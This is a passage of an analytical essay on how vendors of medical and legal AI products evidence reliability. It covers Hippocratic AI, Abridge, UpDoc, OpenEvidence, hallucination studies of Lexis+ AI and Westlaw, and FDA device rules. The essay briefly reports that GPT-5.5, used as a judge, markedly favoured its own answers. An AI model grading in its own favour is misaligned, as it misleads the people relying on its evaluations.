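This is much closer to domain-specific assurance than anything in OpenAI's old use-case review. The testers did the task the product is for, and the company graded errors by severity and repeated the testing as the system changed. The first tier is the weak point, because the independent physicians saw only problems that a tester had noticed and the company's nurses had passed on. An error that nobody spotted would count as correct advice. By Hippocratic's own figures, human clinicians give correct advice on equivalent tasks only 81% of the time. Testers drawn from the same professions probably missed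 some errors, even though spotting a mistake is often easier than avoiding one.

As with the hundred AMIE chats, a count of zero does not rule out rare errors. The width of Hippocratic's confidence interval implies that the company tested the final version on roughly 60,000 interactions. When there are no errors in n test cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, which here is one in 20,000. Hippocratic has since made more than 10 million patient calls, and at that rate 500 of them would have included dangerous advice, though the true number may well be zero.

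For its newer version, Polaris 4, the company reports error rates from audits of live patient calls:

| Task | GPT-4o | Hippocratic's main model alone | Full Polaris 4 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab results and vital signs | 18.0% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| Medications | 10.9% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Handing over to a person | 15.0% | 7.4% | 0.07% |

Mukherjee and colleagues chose GPT-4o because many voice products used it, but OpenAI released it in 2024, so the first column is a poor guide to current general models. The other two columns are more informative because they show that a model Hippocratic built for these calls still mishandled 7.4% of handovers until other models checked its work. Most of the reported safety therefore comes from the checking.

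It is unclear what the 0.07% is a share of. In August 2025 the system immediately transferred 0.26% of connected calls to a person. If 0.07% of all calls were urgent cases that it failed to transfer, it missed about one urgent case in five (0.07 ÷ 0.33). If 0.07% is a share of the decisions about whether to transfer, and most of the errors were unnecessary transfers, the result is excellent. Hippocratic classed all these errors as harmless, which makes the first interpretation less likely. The company also reports that overall escalations, including calls for a person to review within a day, fell from 3.4% to 0.77% in two months. It presents this as a reduction in needless handovers, but a system that had become worse at recognising emergencies would also escalate fewer calls.

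After release, automated raters score every call, and staff review transcripts and incident reports for rare problems. The health system WellSpan used the product for nearly 2 million conversations over 13 months, and patients who rated it were very satisfied. But in a pilot that prepared people for colonoscopies, only 460 of 1,627 patients gave a rating. Patients can judge a caller's patience and kindness, but most can't tell whether its advice about their blood thinner was right.

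### Invented content in visit notes

Abridge's software listens to a medical visit and drafts the note. The company tests the speech recognition and the writing separately. For speech, it uses the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. A serious mistake can have little effect on this rate. If the software drops the "no" from "no chest pain" in a visit of 1,500 words, the mistake adds less than 0.1 percentage points. Abridge's *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation* describes other measures, including how many medical terms the system captures and how well it handles the names of new drugs. The company also compares results across groups of patients, and its clinicians spot-check notes from selected visits.

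Abridge's paper *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* is about statements in a medical note that nothing in the visit supports. Abridge's software looks for these statements and corrects them before the doctor sees a draft. In promoting the paper, Abridge said its technology was six times more likely to find and fix them than standard AI models.

A hospital can't tell from that ratio how many invented statements remain. Suppose 5% of a million drafts contain an invented statement that matters, and the software catches nine in ten. Doctors would then receive 5,000 faulty notes. If they notice half of the errors, 2,500 go into patients' records, where the next doctor has little reason to doubt them. To calculate the actual number, a hospital would need Abridge's error rate before correction, its catch rate, and a study of how carefully busy doctors read their drafts. The evidence so far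 comes from Abridge, which built the detector and chose the comparison.

Abridge's stated use is also widening. HIT Consultant (2026) reported that the company was moving from notes into summaries of patients' charts, decision support during the visit, and billing codes. Checking a note against a recording shows whether the note is faithful to what people said, but decision support needs new tests of whether the advice to the doctor is right.

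### Keeping the language model away from the dose

The FDA cleared UpDoc's prescription software for insulin management in adults on 23 December 2025, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). When UpDoc announced the clearance on 25 June 2026, it called the product the first medical device software to use patient-facing language models. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) attributes the word "first" to the company.

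The design limits what the language model can get wrong. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*, drawing on the FDA's decision summary, describes a conversation service that talks with the patient and logs blood sugar, meals, symptoms and missed doses, and a separate clinical service that carries out a physician's insulin instructions. For example, the physician might specify two more units if the morning reading stays above a certain level for three days.

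With this separation, the language model is not permitted to make up a dosing rule. It could still log the wrong reading, and the clinical service would then apply the doctor's rule to that wrong number. Hippocratic reports the same hazard on its calls, where many apparent reasoning errors began with a misheard drug name or a swapped digit.

UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which the FDA judges whether a device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The FDA's decision is independent confirmation of this for one use of one version, and it does not show that patients' diabetes improves. UpDoc also describes its product as a platform on which clinicians can deploy AI agents for various care tasks, but the clearance for insulin management is not evidence that the product is safe or effective for the others.

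### Doctors compare OpenEvidence with general assistants

OpenEvidence answers doctors' questions from the medical literature and cites its sources. The company estimates that 40% of US physicians use it. In June 2026, two groups of researchers published comparisons of OpenEvidence with leading general models and reached opposite results.

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study that Eric Oermann and colleagues at the New York hospital system NYU Langone submitted in December 2025. They compared two reference tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The systems answered 500 questions from MedQA and HealthBench, and three AI models judged the answers. Peer reviewers objected that the general models might have seen the benchmark answers in training, so the team added 100 questions based on what physicians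 had really asked. Three doctors from a panel of 12 rated each answer to these questions without knowing which system had written it. The general models outperformed the clinical tools on all three sets of questions.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and complained about the contaminated benchmarks. It also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competitor. UpToDate criticised the small sample. Others could not reproduce the sample because the team released only example questions. Oermann stood by the study and said the researchers had made the disclosures the journal required. The contamination objection is a good one, but it doesn't apply to the 100 real questions, which two outside experts told Spichak were the most compelling part of the study.

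In the other study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 practising physicians compared pairs of unlabelled answers to 620 of the questions that doctors had sent to OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. The questions were matched to the physicians' specialties. The table shows how often the physicians preferred a system minus how often they preferred its rival, in percentage points, when they saw only the text of the answers.

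| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness | Quality of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 | +38.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 |

No author works for OpenEvidence, and Feng did the analysis without knowing which system was which. But the company supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the doctors. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% finished the survey. About half of those who finished had OpenEvidence accounts. They favoured OpenEvidence more strongly, though doctors without accounts preferred it too.

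Some of the gap may have come from answer length. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and when its answer was longer, doctors rated it about as accurate as its rivals' answers. OpenEvidence still won when its answers were shorter. It also won on questions from HealthBench, a test OpenAI created, though by a smaller margin.

Feng and colleagues also asked the three general models to judge the same pairs. GPT-5.5 markedly favoured its own answers. The models generally agreed with the doctors on which system was best, but even the models' combined rankings were almost unrelated to the doctors' rankings. This is a reason to put less weight on the part of the NYU study that used AI judges.

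Both studies may be right about the questions they used. The NYU team took its real questions from a hospital's ChatGPT system, and Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence, so each kind of product did best on questions that doctors had chosen to bring to it. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, described such a division to Spichak, with OpenEvidence used for a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

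Neither study shows that a tool is safe. A doctor can find one answer more accurate than another even when both are bad. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT told Spichak that there was not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' health. Rodman thought reference material shouldn't have to meet that standard. He has a point, since hospitals don't run trials of textbooks, but a textbook doesn't write a new answer for each patient. Even without tracking patients' recovery, a maker can measure how often doctors act on wrong answers.

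### What a benchmark score leaves out

A dosing tool with a higher benchmark score can still cause more harm. Suppose two tools each answer 1,000 questions. The first is right 98% of the time, and its 20 errors are absurd doses, so pharmacists catch all but one. The second is right 99% of the time, but its ten errors look reasonable, so pharmacists catch only two and eight wrong doses reach the ward.

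Medical training can improve a model, but a larger general model may still score higher. *Medmarks* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from and found that the extra training often helped. *LiveMedBench* (2026) found that general models consistently outscored specialised medical ones, with GPT-5.2 well ahead at 39.2%. Size may also explain why GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT.

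Test results also depend on the kind of question. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on tasks closer to real clinical records. Several models, including a small version of Google's MedGemma, had improved on exams after medical training but did worse on these tasks than the models they were built from. The best general models scored only about 60%. Exam scores could therefore mislead a hospital about which model to buy for reading records, even before it considers how its staff would use the answers.

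### A narrow product that failed

IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked possible treatments for a cancer patient after an oncologist entered the patient's details. It was trained by specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. In July 2018, Ross and Swetlitz reported in the health news outlet STAT that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. According to the documents, the cause was training on a small number of invented patients. In one example, a man was already bleeding heavily, and the software suggested a drug that can cause severe bleeding. The hospital said it believed this recommendation came from testing, not from the care of a real patient.

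Published evaluations of Watson for Oncology had looked better. Somashekhar and colleagues reported in 2018 that the software agreed with a panel of doctors in Bengaluru on 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. But the software adds little when it agrees with doctors who would have made the same choice without it, and the agreement rate doesn't show who was right in the other 45 or so cases, where the software might have helped or harmed someone. Researchers knew what to test because the product had a stated use, but IBM sold it before anyone had shown that patients did better with it.

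### Woebot and the cost of a medical claim

Woebot was a therapy chatbot with scripted conversations, so it was much less likely than a language model to say something its makers had not anticipated. Its founder, the psychologist Alison Darcy, closed the app on 30 June 2025. The company had raised $123 million, according to Refractor's *Therapy shock*, and in 2021 the FDA had given its treatment for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but doesn't authorise sale.

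Darcy blamed the therapy chatbot's shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation (Aguilar, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, 2025). Those problems began before the company tried to add generative AI, when it also found that the FDA had issued no guidance on how to test products based on language models. Darcy thought AI was moving faster than the agency could regulate it (STAT, *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down*, 2025). A team of nine stayed on to build something that would avoid FDA regulation.

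Founders of failed products have reason to blame regulators, and Woebot also had a commercial problem. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* attributes the closure to regulatory uncertainty and a wider preference for generative systems, which adapt better to what people write. Refractor noted that people were already turning to ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support. Woebot had to pay for evidence because it wanted to claim that its product treated depression, while its users could have more fluent conversations with assistants whose makers made no such claim. This gives companies a reason to avoid stating a medical use, even if they don't want to sell a general-purpose product.

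### When the model underneath changes

Hippocratic trained its own models for Polaris, so it controls when they change. Abridge relies more on other companies' models. It says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought a 25% relative improvement in the specificity of its output on part of its quality test, and it is also training its own model based on NVIDIA's open Nemotron models. OpenAI supplies Abridge while also selling hospitals its own product, ChatGPT for Healthcare.

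An update that improves a product on one measure can make it worse on another. A new model that writes more specific notes might also invent more specific details, so Abridge would have to repeat its checks for unsupported statements. Building a system from separate models makes repairs easier but does not remove this problem. The *Polaris* paper describes specialist models that the company can update one at a time, but warns that they can give the main model conflicting tasks, so a new medication checker could pass its own tests and still disrupt the call.

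When a medical device is changed, its maker has to show that it is still safe, even if an AI lab made the change. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper, which seeks comment and does not set rules, suggests retesting a modified device on the same capabilities that were tested before release. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists the monitoring options under consideration, which include periodic retests, independent clinicians reviewing samples of real use, and watching for gradual changes in performance. The FDA also asks whether AI supervisors could do some of this work, and how the agency should handle updates to models that device makers buy from others.

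The difficulty is largely cost. To show with 95% confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than one call in 10,000, a vendor needs about 30,000 test calls without a serious error. At ten minutes each, those calls take 5,000 hours of clinicians' time. If the lab updates its model six times a year and the vendor repeats the full test for each update, the vendor needs about 17 full-time nurses just to make the calls. The vendor could instead test a small sample and accept more uncertainty, or keep using the old model for as long as the lab offers it.

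Outside researchers have even less chance of keeping up. Feng and colleagues considered the cost of collecting new expert ratings a barrier to updating their comparison. They could identify the version of OpenEvidence they tested only by its date, 15 June 2026, because the product had no version number. A hospital that relies on their result cannot easily check whether its doctors are still using that version.

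## How legal AI vendors establish that an answer can be relied on

No regulator approves legal research software the way the FDA clears medical devices. A law firm that buys it depends on its vendor contract, its lawyers' duty to check their work, and courts that punish lawyers for false citations. Legal products therefore show how much assurance specialist vendors provide when no agency requires it.

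The best-known failure involved a general-purpose assistant. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, a New York lawyer filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge sanctioned him in 2023. Legal vendors soon advertised products that they said would avoid this. Casetext wrote that its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts", and LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested claims like these in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) and found them overstated.

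### How a legal product finds and checks its sources

Without a search tool, a language model answers from what it absorbed in training. Asked about an obscure case, it may produce a plausible name and year that are both wrong. Legal research products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model receives relevant documents before it answers:

1. Software searches the vendor's database of cases, statutes and commentary for passages that resemble the question.
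2. A language model receives those passages along with the question and writes an answer.
3. The software links each citation to the document. In Lexis+ AI, a citation without a link is one that LexisNexis could not match to its database, as the company's product chief told LawSites (2024).
4. A citator, which is an index of how later courts have treated each case, shows whether the case is still good law. LexisNexis has one called Shepard's, and Westlaw, which belongs to Thomson Reuters, has KeyCite.
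5. A lawyer opens the sources and decides whether they support the answer.

The first four steps make it much harder for a wholly invented case to reach the lawyer, but they do not ensure that the answer describes a real case correctly.

### A real case that struck the law down

In the 2024 tests, Lexis+ AI wrote that a new Missouri law made it a misdemeanour to sleep or camp on state land without permission. It cited *Byrd v. State*, a real Missouri Supreme Court decision, but the court had described the law there and then struck it down.

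A lawyer who trusted the answer might warn a homeless client about a crime that no longer existed. The link to *Byrd* would work, because the case is real. Nothing would trigger a citator warning, because the court had struck down the statute and nobody had overruled the decision. The lawyer would have to read the decision to find the mistake. In another answer, Lexis+ AI relied on an abortion standard that the US Supreme Court had overturned in 2022, and the case it linked carried a positive symbol from Shepard's.

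Magesh and colleagues thought such errors could be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, and they suspected that the software was hiding citations that KeyCite had flagged. If so, this safeguard made the problem worse, because the lawyer would see the rule without any warning that the case had been overruled.

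Software may eventually do some of the checking. *Benchmarking Legal Hallucination Detection*, from a Princeton lab, introduces a benchmark of legal brief excerpts with planted errors that measures how well AI systems verify citations. According to the paper, no earlier benchmark had tested this.

### Stanford's 202 questions

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, publicly registered their questions before running the tests so they couldn't be accused of picking ones the products got wrong. Of the 202 questions, 80 were general legal research, 70 depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The team put the questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products and GPT-4, then graded the answers by hand. Another grader independently marked 48 of the answers and agreed with the team's grades 85% of the time.

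An answer counted as a hallucination if it said something false or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if it was a refusal or was correct but cited no sources, and as accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, ignoring incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
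| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three legal tools, but it also answered more of the questions. Among direct answers alone, Magesh and colleagues found that the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI kept its overall error rate down largely by not giving complete answers to most questions.

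The comparison put GPT-4 at a disadvantage because it had no search tool and was told not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". Westlaw's product also appears to run on GPT-4. The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of adding a legal database to a general model than about specialised models.

A better database would not fix every error. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, but 61% of Westlaw's involved a reasoning error, often after the tool had found relevant documents. In one answer, Westlaw's tool presented a company's announcement about its customers' property rights as the court's view.

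Westlaw also wrote longer answers, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's and made errors at the same rate per word, about 31% of its answers would have contained an error. Westlaw's figure was 44%, so length probably explains only part of the difference.

### The vendors object

The only Thomson Reuters product in the first version of the study, released in May 2024, was Ask Practical Law AI, not Westlaw's research tool. Ask Practical Law AI searches how-to guides and templates instead of case law, and Thomson Reuters complained that Stanford had used it for research into primary law, "which is not its intended use".

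This objection was reasonable, since a test should match what a product is for. But Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, and Magesh and colleagues noted that the company marketed the Practical Law database for general legal research. After the criticism, Thomson Reuters gave them access, and they revised the study within weeks. The Westlaw tool, which the company had called the right product for the work, hallucinated about twice as often as the Practical Law tool.

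Thomson Reuters then put Westlaw's accuracy at about 90% in internal testing "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Both figures could be right, because Stanford's questions were deliberately difficult and its 42% counts only answers that were both correct and complete. Only the vendors know what their customers usually ask, so a vendor's test on real questions could be more informative than Stanford's. But outsiders would need to see the questions and the grading to judge it.

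LexisNexis objected that Stanford's definition of hallucination was broader than its own, and said it had released an improved version after the tests. It told customers that it promised "not perfection" but that all linked citations would be free of hallucinations. The answer about camping in Missouri met that standard.

### ChatGPT matches legal products on accuracy

The next independent comparisons came from Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. In February 2025, it compared four legal products with lawyers on seven tasks, using questions from law firms. Harvey's assistant scored 94.8% on questions about documents, and the lawyers scored 70.1%. The lawyers did better at researching company filings and at editing contracts, where they scored 79.7% and the best product scored 65.0%. An AI model graded the answers because grading them all by hand would have taken one person more than 400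 hours. The study included no general-purpose assistant.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* study of legal research, published that October, added ChatGPT and compared it with products from three small vendors, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and with lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. Law firms wrote 200 questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them.

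ChatGPT and the legal products each averaged 80% for accuracy. The legal products scored slightly higher overall because they did 6 points better on the quality of their sources. All four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, ahead of the lawyers' 69%. ChatGPT could search the web, unlike the version of GPT-4 in the Stanford study. This may be why it came so close to the legal products, though the two studies used different products and questions.

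The overall score is a poor measure of whether a lawyer can rely on an answer. Accuracy made up 50% of it, sources 40% and presentation 10%, so a wrong answer with good sources and presentation could in principle earn half marks. The lawyers received fewer zeros than the AI products. They lost many points by giving short answers that left out some of what the law firms expected, which is usually less dangerous than being wrong.

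The October study did not include the biggest legal research companies, Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis and vLex, so it can't show whether ChatGPT had caught up with the products most lawyers use. Vals AI also lets vendors withdraw before publication. LexisNexis withdrew from three tasks in the February study after Vals AI had written the report. Companies are more likely to stay in if they expect to look good, so the published scores probably overstate how well legal products perform as a whole.

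In 2026 Vals AI began testing general models with access to a case-law search. On its Legal Research Bench, every model scored 6 to 17 points lower when it had to reconcile conflicting authorities from different courts or jurisdictions. Stanford had found a similar weakness two years earlier, when Westlaw's tool produced an answer saying that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do.

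### Tests that vendors design

Harvey, which built a custom case-law model with OpenAI before turning to general ones, created BigLaw Bench to test AI on the work that large law firms bill for. Harvey had its own team of lawyers design the tasks. Graders add points for what an answer should contain, subtract points for hallucinations and other faults, and divide by the maximum, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Launches Legal GenAI Evaluation System* (2024):

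score = (points earned − penalties) ÷ maximum points

Suppose a memo is worth 20 points. One answer earns 18 but loses 3 for inventing a case, and another earns 15 without any false statements. Both score 75%, although only the first could get a lawyer sanctioned. Harvey justified the penalties by citing the effort people spend correcting errors. That makes sense if someone notices the invented case, but the score doesn't reflect what happens if nobody does.

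Harvey gives answers a separate "source score", which measures how well they connect factual statements to documents. This is closer to what a lawyer needs to check an answer, but it doesn't measure whether lawyers check.

By May 2026 a general model, Claude Opus 4.7, had scored 90.9% on BigLaw Bench, as Fortune (2026) reported when Anthropic expanded its own legal tools. But on Harvey's newer Legal Agent Benchmark, a model must satisfy every criterion to pass a task, according to *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026). The best model passed only 27% of tasks on Vals AI's version of that benchmark, *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, in November 2026.

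The tasks are harder, but the scoring method also affects the results. If a task has ten criteria and a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A law firm that wants finished work will care more about how often the model meets every criterion, while a firm that wants a first draft may find a partial-credit score more useful.

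Harvey's choice of questions can also make models look worse than they would in ordinary use. For BigLaw Bench: Research, Harvey and its data partner Snorkel AI chose case-law problems that leading models could not solve even with web search. These problems help developers find weaknesses, but a law firm can't use them to estimate how often its lawyers will get a wrong answer.

Thomson Reuters now has its own benchmark, CoCoBench. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026), the company says it had experienced attorneys review its product's work on 50 complex tasks. Even if none of the 50 answers had contained a serious error, the true rate of such errors could still be about 6%.

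These benchmarks mostly leave out the lawyer who uses the product. A better test would give lawyers realistic assignments, plant some wrong answers, and count how many end up in the finished work. It would also have to include time pressure, because a lawyer with an hour before a deadline may not open every link.

### Lawyers bear the consequences

American lawyers have a professional duty to be competent and to supervise work that others do for them. In practice, this makes them responsible for the software's errors. Magesh and colleagues argued that lawyers must therefore either check every statement, and lose much of the time they hoped to save, or rely on a product without knowing how often it fails.

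Customers can run their own tests, and Dahn, who managed Westlaw's products, encouraged them to compare Westlaw with its competitors. But testing is difficult even for a rich firm. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half on one product without developing hard metrics, because checking the answers took so much work that any gain in efficiency was difficult to measure. Contracts can also restrict testing. LexisNexis's terms prohibited automated queries, so the Stanford team had to paste its questions in by hand.

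Courts punish the lawyer who files a false citation, not the company that made the software. A federal judge in New York ended one case over an attorney's false AI citations and ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Opponents in court have good reason to look up every citation, a check that medicine lacks. That check doesn't cover private letters of advice to clients, because the other side doesn't read them.

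Courts have also punished lawyers who misdescribed real cases. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. His correction only deleted the quotation marks, so the filing still misdescribed the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500, although he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. A 2026 change to one state's court rules covers both kinds of error. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), filings there must include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

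Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal AI vendor Vaquill. The programmer Willison (2025) recalled hoping that publicity about the first such case in 2023 would teach other lawyers to avoid the mistake.

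That total does not separate general-purpose assistants from legal products, but some individual cases identify the tool. ChatGPT invented the citations in *Mata*. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer in September 2026 over police testimony that ChatGPT had made up. UNC Law Library cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeal, for errors by legal research systems.

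Even a full breakdown by product would not show which was safer, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with each. Judges can also spot a nonexistent case more easily than a real one that the lawyer has misread. If legal products mostly make the second kind of error, the database will understate their share of the errors.

### Better sources, but not much better evidence

Legal products seem to find better sources than general assistants, but their advantage in accuracy is less certain. In 2024 they made fewer errors than GPT-4 without search, but a year later three of them were no more accurate than ChatGPT with search. Nobody has published a comparable test of the leading legal products against the general assistants of late 2026.

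Specialisation improved the evidence mainly by making the products easier for outsiders to test. Because the vendors had said what their products were for, Stanford researchers could write suitable questions and check specific promises. But Magesh and colleagues found that in 2024 the legal vendors published no benchmark results, while general AI developers published some. The vendors have since released benchmarks, but attorneys reviewed only 50 tasks for Thomson Reuters, far fewer than Hippocratic AI's 300,000 practice calls.

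LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sold products with a stated use, had decades of experience in law and served customers who cared about accuracy, yet they advertised reliability before publishing evidence of it. This counts against the idea that labs provide so little domain-specific assurance mainly because they sell general-purpose products. Medical vendors may publish more partly because regulators and hospitals demand it. They also have more to prove, since a mistake by an insulin product can injure a patient before anyone reviews it, while a lawyer usually has time to read the case.

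## How rules based on a product's stated purpose treat a general assistant

Medical software, unlike legal research software, often needs a regulator's approval. Whether it does depends largely on what its maker says it is for. A general-purpose assistant can answer a question about a drug dose even though nobody sells it as a dosing tool, so a company may avoid the duty to produce evidence for that use by not claiming it.

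### Intended use in American device law

US law defines a medical device by its purpose. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes the definition, which covers software "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treating or preventing disease. The same program can therefore be a device if one company sells it for diagnosis but not if another sells it for a non-medical purpose. When the FDA decides what a company intends, its regulations allow it to consider the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it, as well as what the company says.

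Some software with a medical purpose still escapes regulation. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded certain programs that support clinicians. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. A program must meet all four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and monitoring equipment.
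2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms, clinical guidelines or published studies.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA draws fine distinctions. A single blood sugar result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a signal. A program that gives one specific answer instead of a list of options normally counts as directing the doctor, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), did not consider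 the new guidance a fundamental move toward deregulation.

### A digoxin question from a doctor and from a patient

Suppose a company sold a general-purpose assistant for medical use and hoped to qualify for the exclusion. The table shows how the four conditions apply to a question about the 78-year-old woman who needs a low dose of digoxin.

| Condition | Her doctor asks | She asks |
|---|---|---|
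| No images or device signals | Met if the doctor types in blood results, but not if the doctor uploads a heart tracing | The same |
| Medical information | Met if the answer uses her records and accepted guidelines, but doubtful if it uses unidentified text from training | The same |
| Recommendations to a professional | Met for a list of options, while a single dose may depend on the FDA's leeway | Not met |
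| A professional can check the basis | Possible with clear sources and enough time, but not in an emergency | Not met |

The doctor's column has no fixed result, because one conversation can meet the conditions and then stop meeting them. In one FDA example, a program that warns a doctor about low potassium when the doctor prescribes digoxin is not a device. In another, a program that estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates an antidote is a device, because its output is specific and the decision is urgent. A general-purpose assistant will attempt either task if someone asks. The FDA assesses a product function by function, which is easier when the maker has decided in advance what the functions are.

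The requirement that doctors be able to check the basis for an answer is especially demanding. The FDA recommends that the software or its label identify the intended users and patients, describe the data behind the recommendations, and report the results of clinical studies. One of its examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, which the developer trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA considers it a device, partly because doctors can't see which variables influenced the recommendation or whether the developer kept its training and validation data separate. A lab that keeps its training data secret might have the same problem. The FDA allows other ways of meeting this condition, so an assistant that gives doctors the relevant guidelines might qualify. But a maker that followed the FDA's recommendations would be doing much of what domain-specific assurance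 requires, even for a product that needs no approval.

The rule for patients and caregivers is simpler. Software that gives them such recommendations is a device under the guidance, and one example is a calculator that tells someone with diabetes how much insulin to take with a meal. The FDA is more lenient with some low-risk products. It revised its policy on general wellness products in the same month, according to DLA Piper's *FDA updates its Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidances* (2026), but recommending a digoxin dose is not general wellness advice.

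An assistant that advises patients can't rely on the exclusion for clinicians' software, so its maker has to argue that it never intended the product for medical use. UpDoc needed FDA clearance to manage insulin under a doctor's instructions, while anyone can ask ChatGPT about insulin even if OpenAI never claimed that use. If the FDA accepts the argument about intent, a company that states a narrow purpose has to produce more evidence than one that states none, even when patients ask both products the same thing.

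### The exemption's words in OpenAI's contract

In OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) of 13 November, the contract terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI sells to hospitals, closely follow the wording of US medical device law.

| Subject | US device law | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Images and signals | Excluded software must not be meant to "acquire, process, or analyze a medical image or a signal" | Customers may not use the product "to analyze medical images or patterns/signals from signal acquisition systems" |
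| Reliance | The maker must not intend doctors to "rely primarily on any of such recommendations" | Users must decide "without relying primarily or solely on the output" |
| Purpose | A device is "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions" | OpenAI does not mean any of its services for "the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition" |

OpenAI's term even mentions two of the FDA's examples of a pattern, ECG waveforms and genomic sequences. OpenAI doesn't explain the term, but the overlap suggests that it wrote the restrictions to keep the product within the exclusion.

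A hospital therefore cannot learn much from the term about what the product does well. The ban would make legal sense even if OpenAI's models read heart tracings better than they read doctors' notes. It follows a legal boundary, whereas the dosing tool refuses to advise on children because of a gap in the evidence. The terms also do not specify whether the model will refuse a tracing that a doctor uploads anyway.

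The last row of the table is also hard to reconcile with the rest. OpenAI says none of its services is meant for diagnosis or treatment, yet it tells users of ChatGPT for Healthcare how to exercise judgement when making decisions about patients. OpenAI could argue that informing a doctor's decision differs from making a diagnosis. But it would have less need for the narrower restrictions if the general disclaimer were certain to keep the product unregulated.

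### European rules for models and for uses

The EU AI Act has one set of duties for general-purpose models and another for high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models must usually document them, give information to businesses that build on them, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. These duties apply whatever the model is for, and none of them requires a study of the model's dosing advice.

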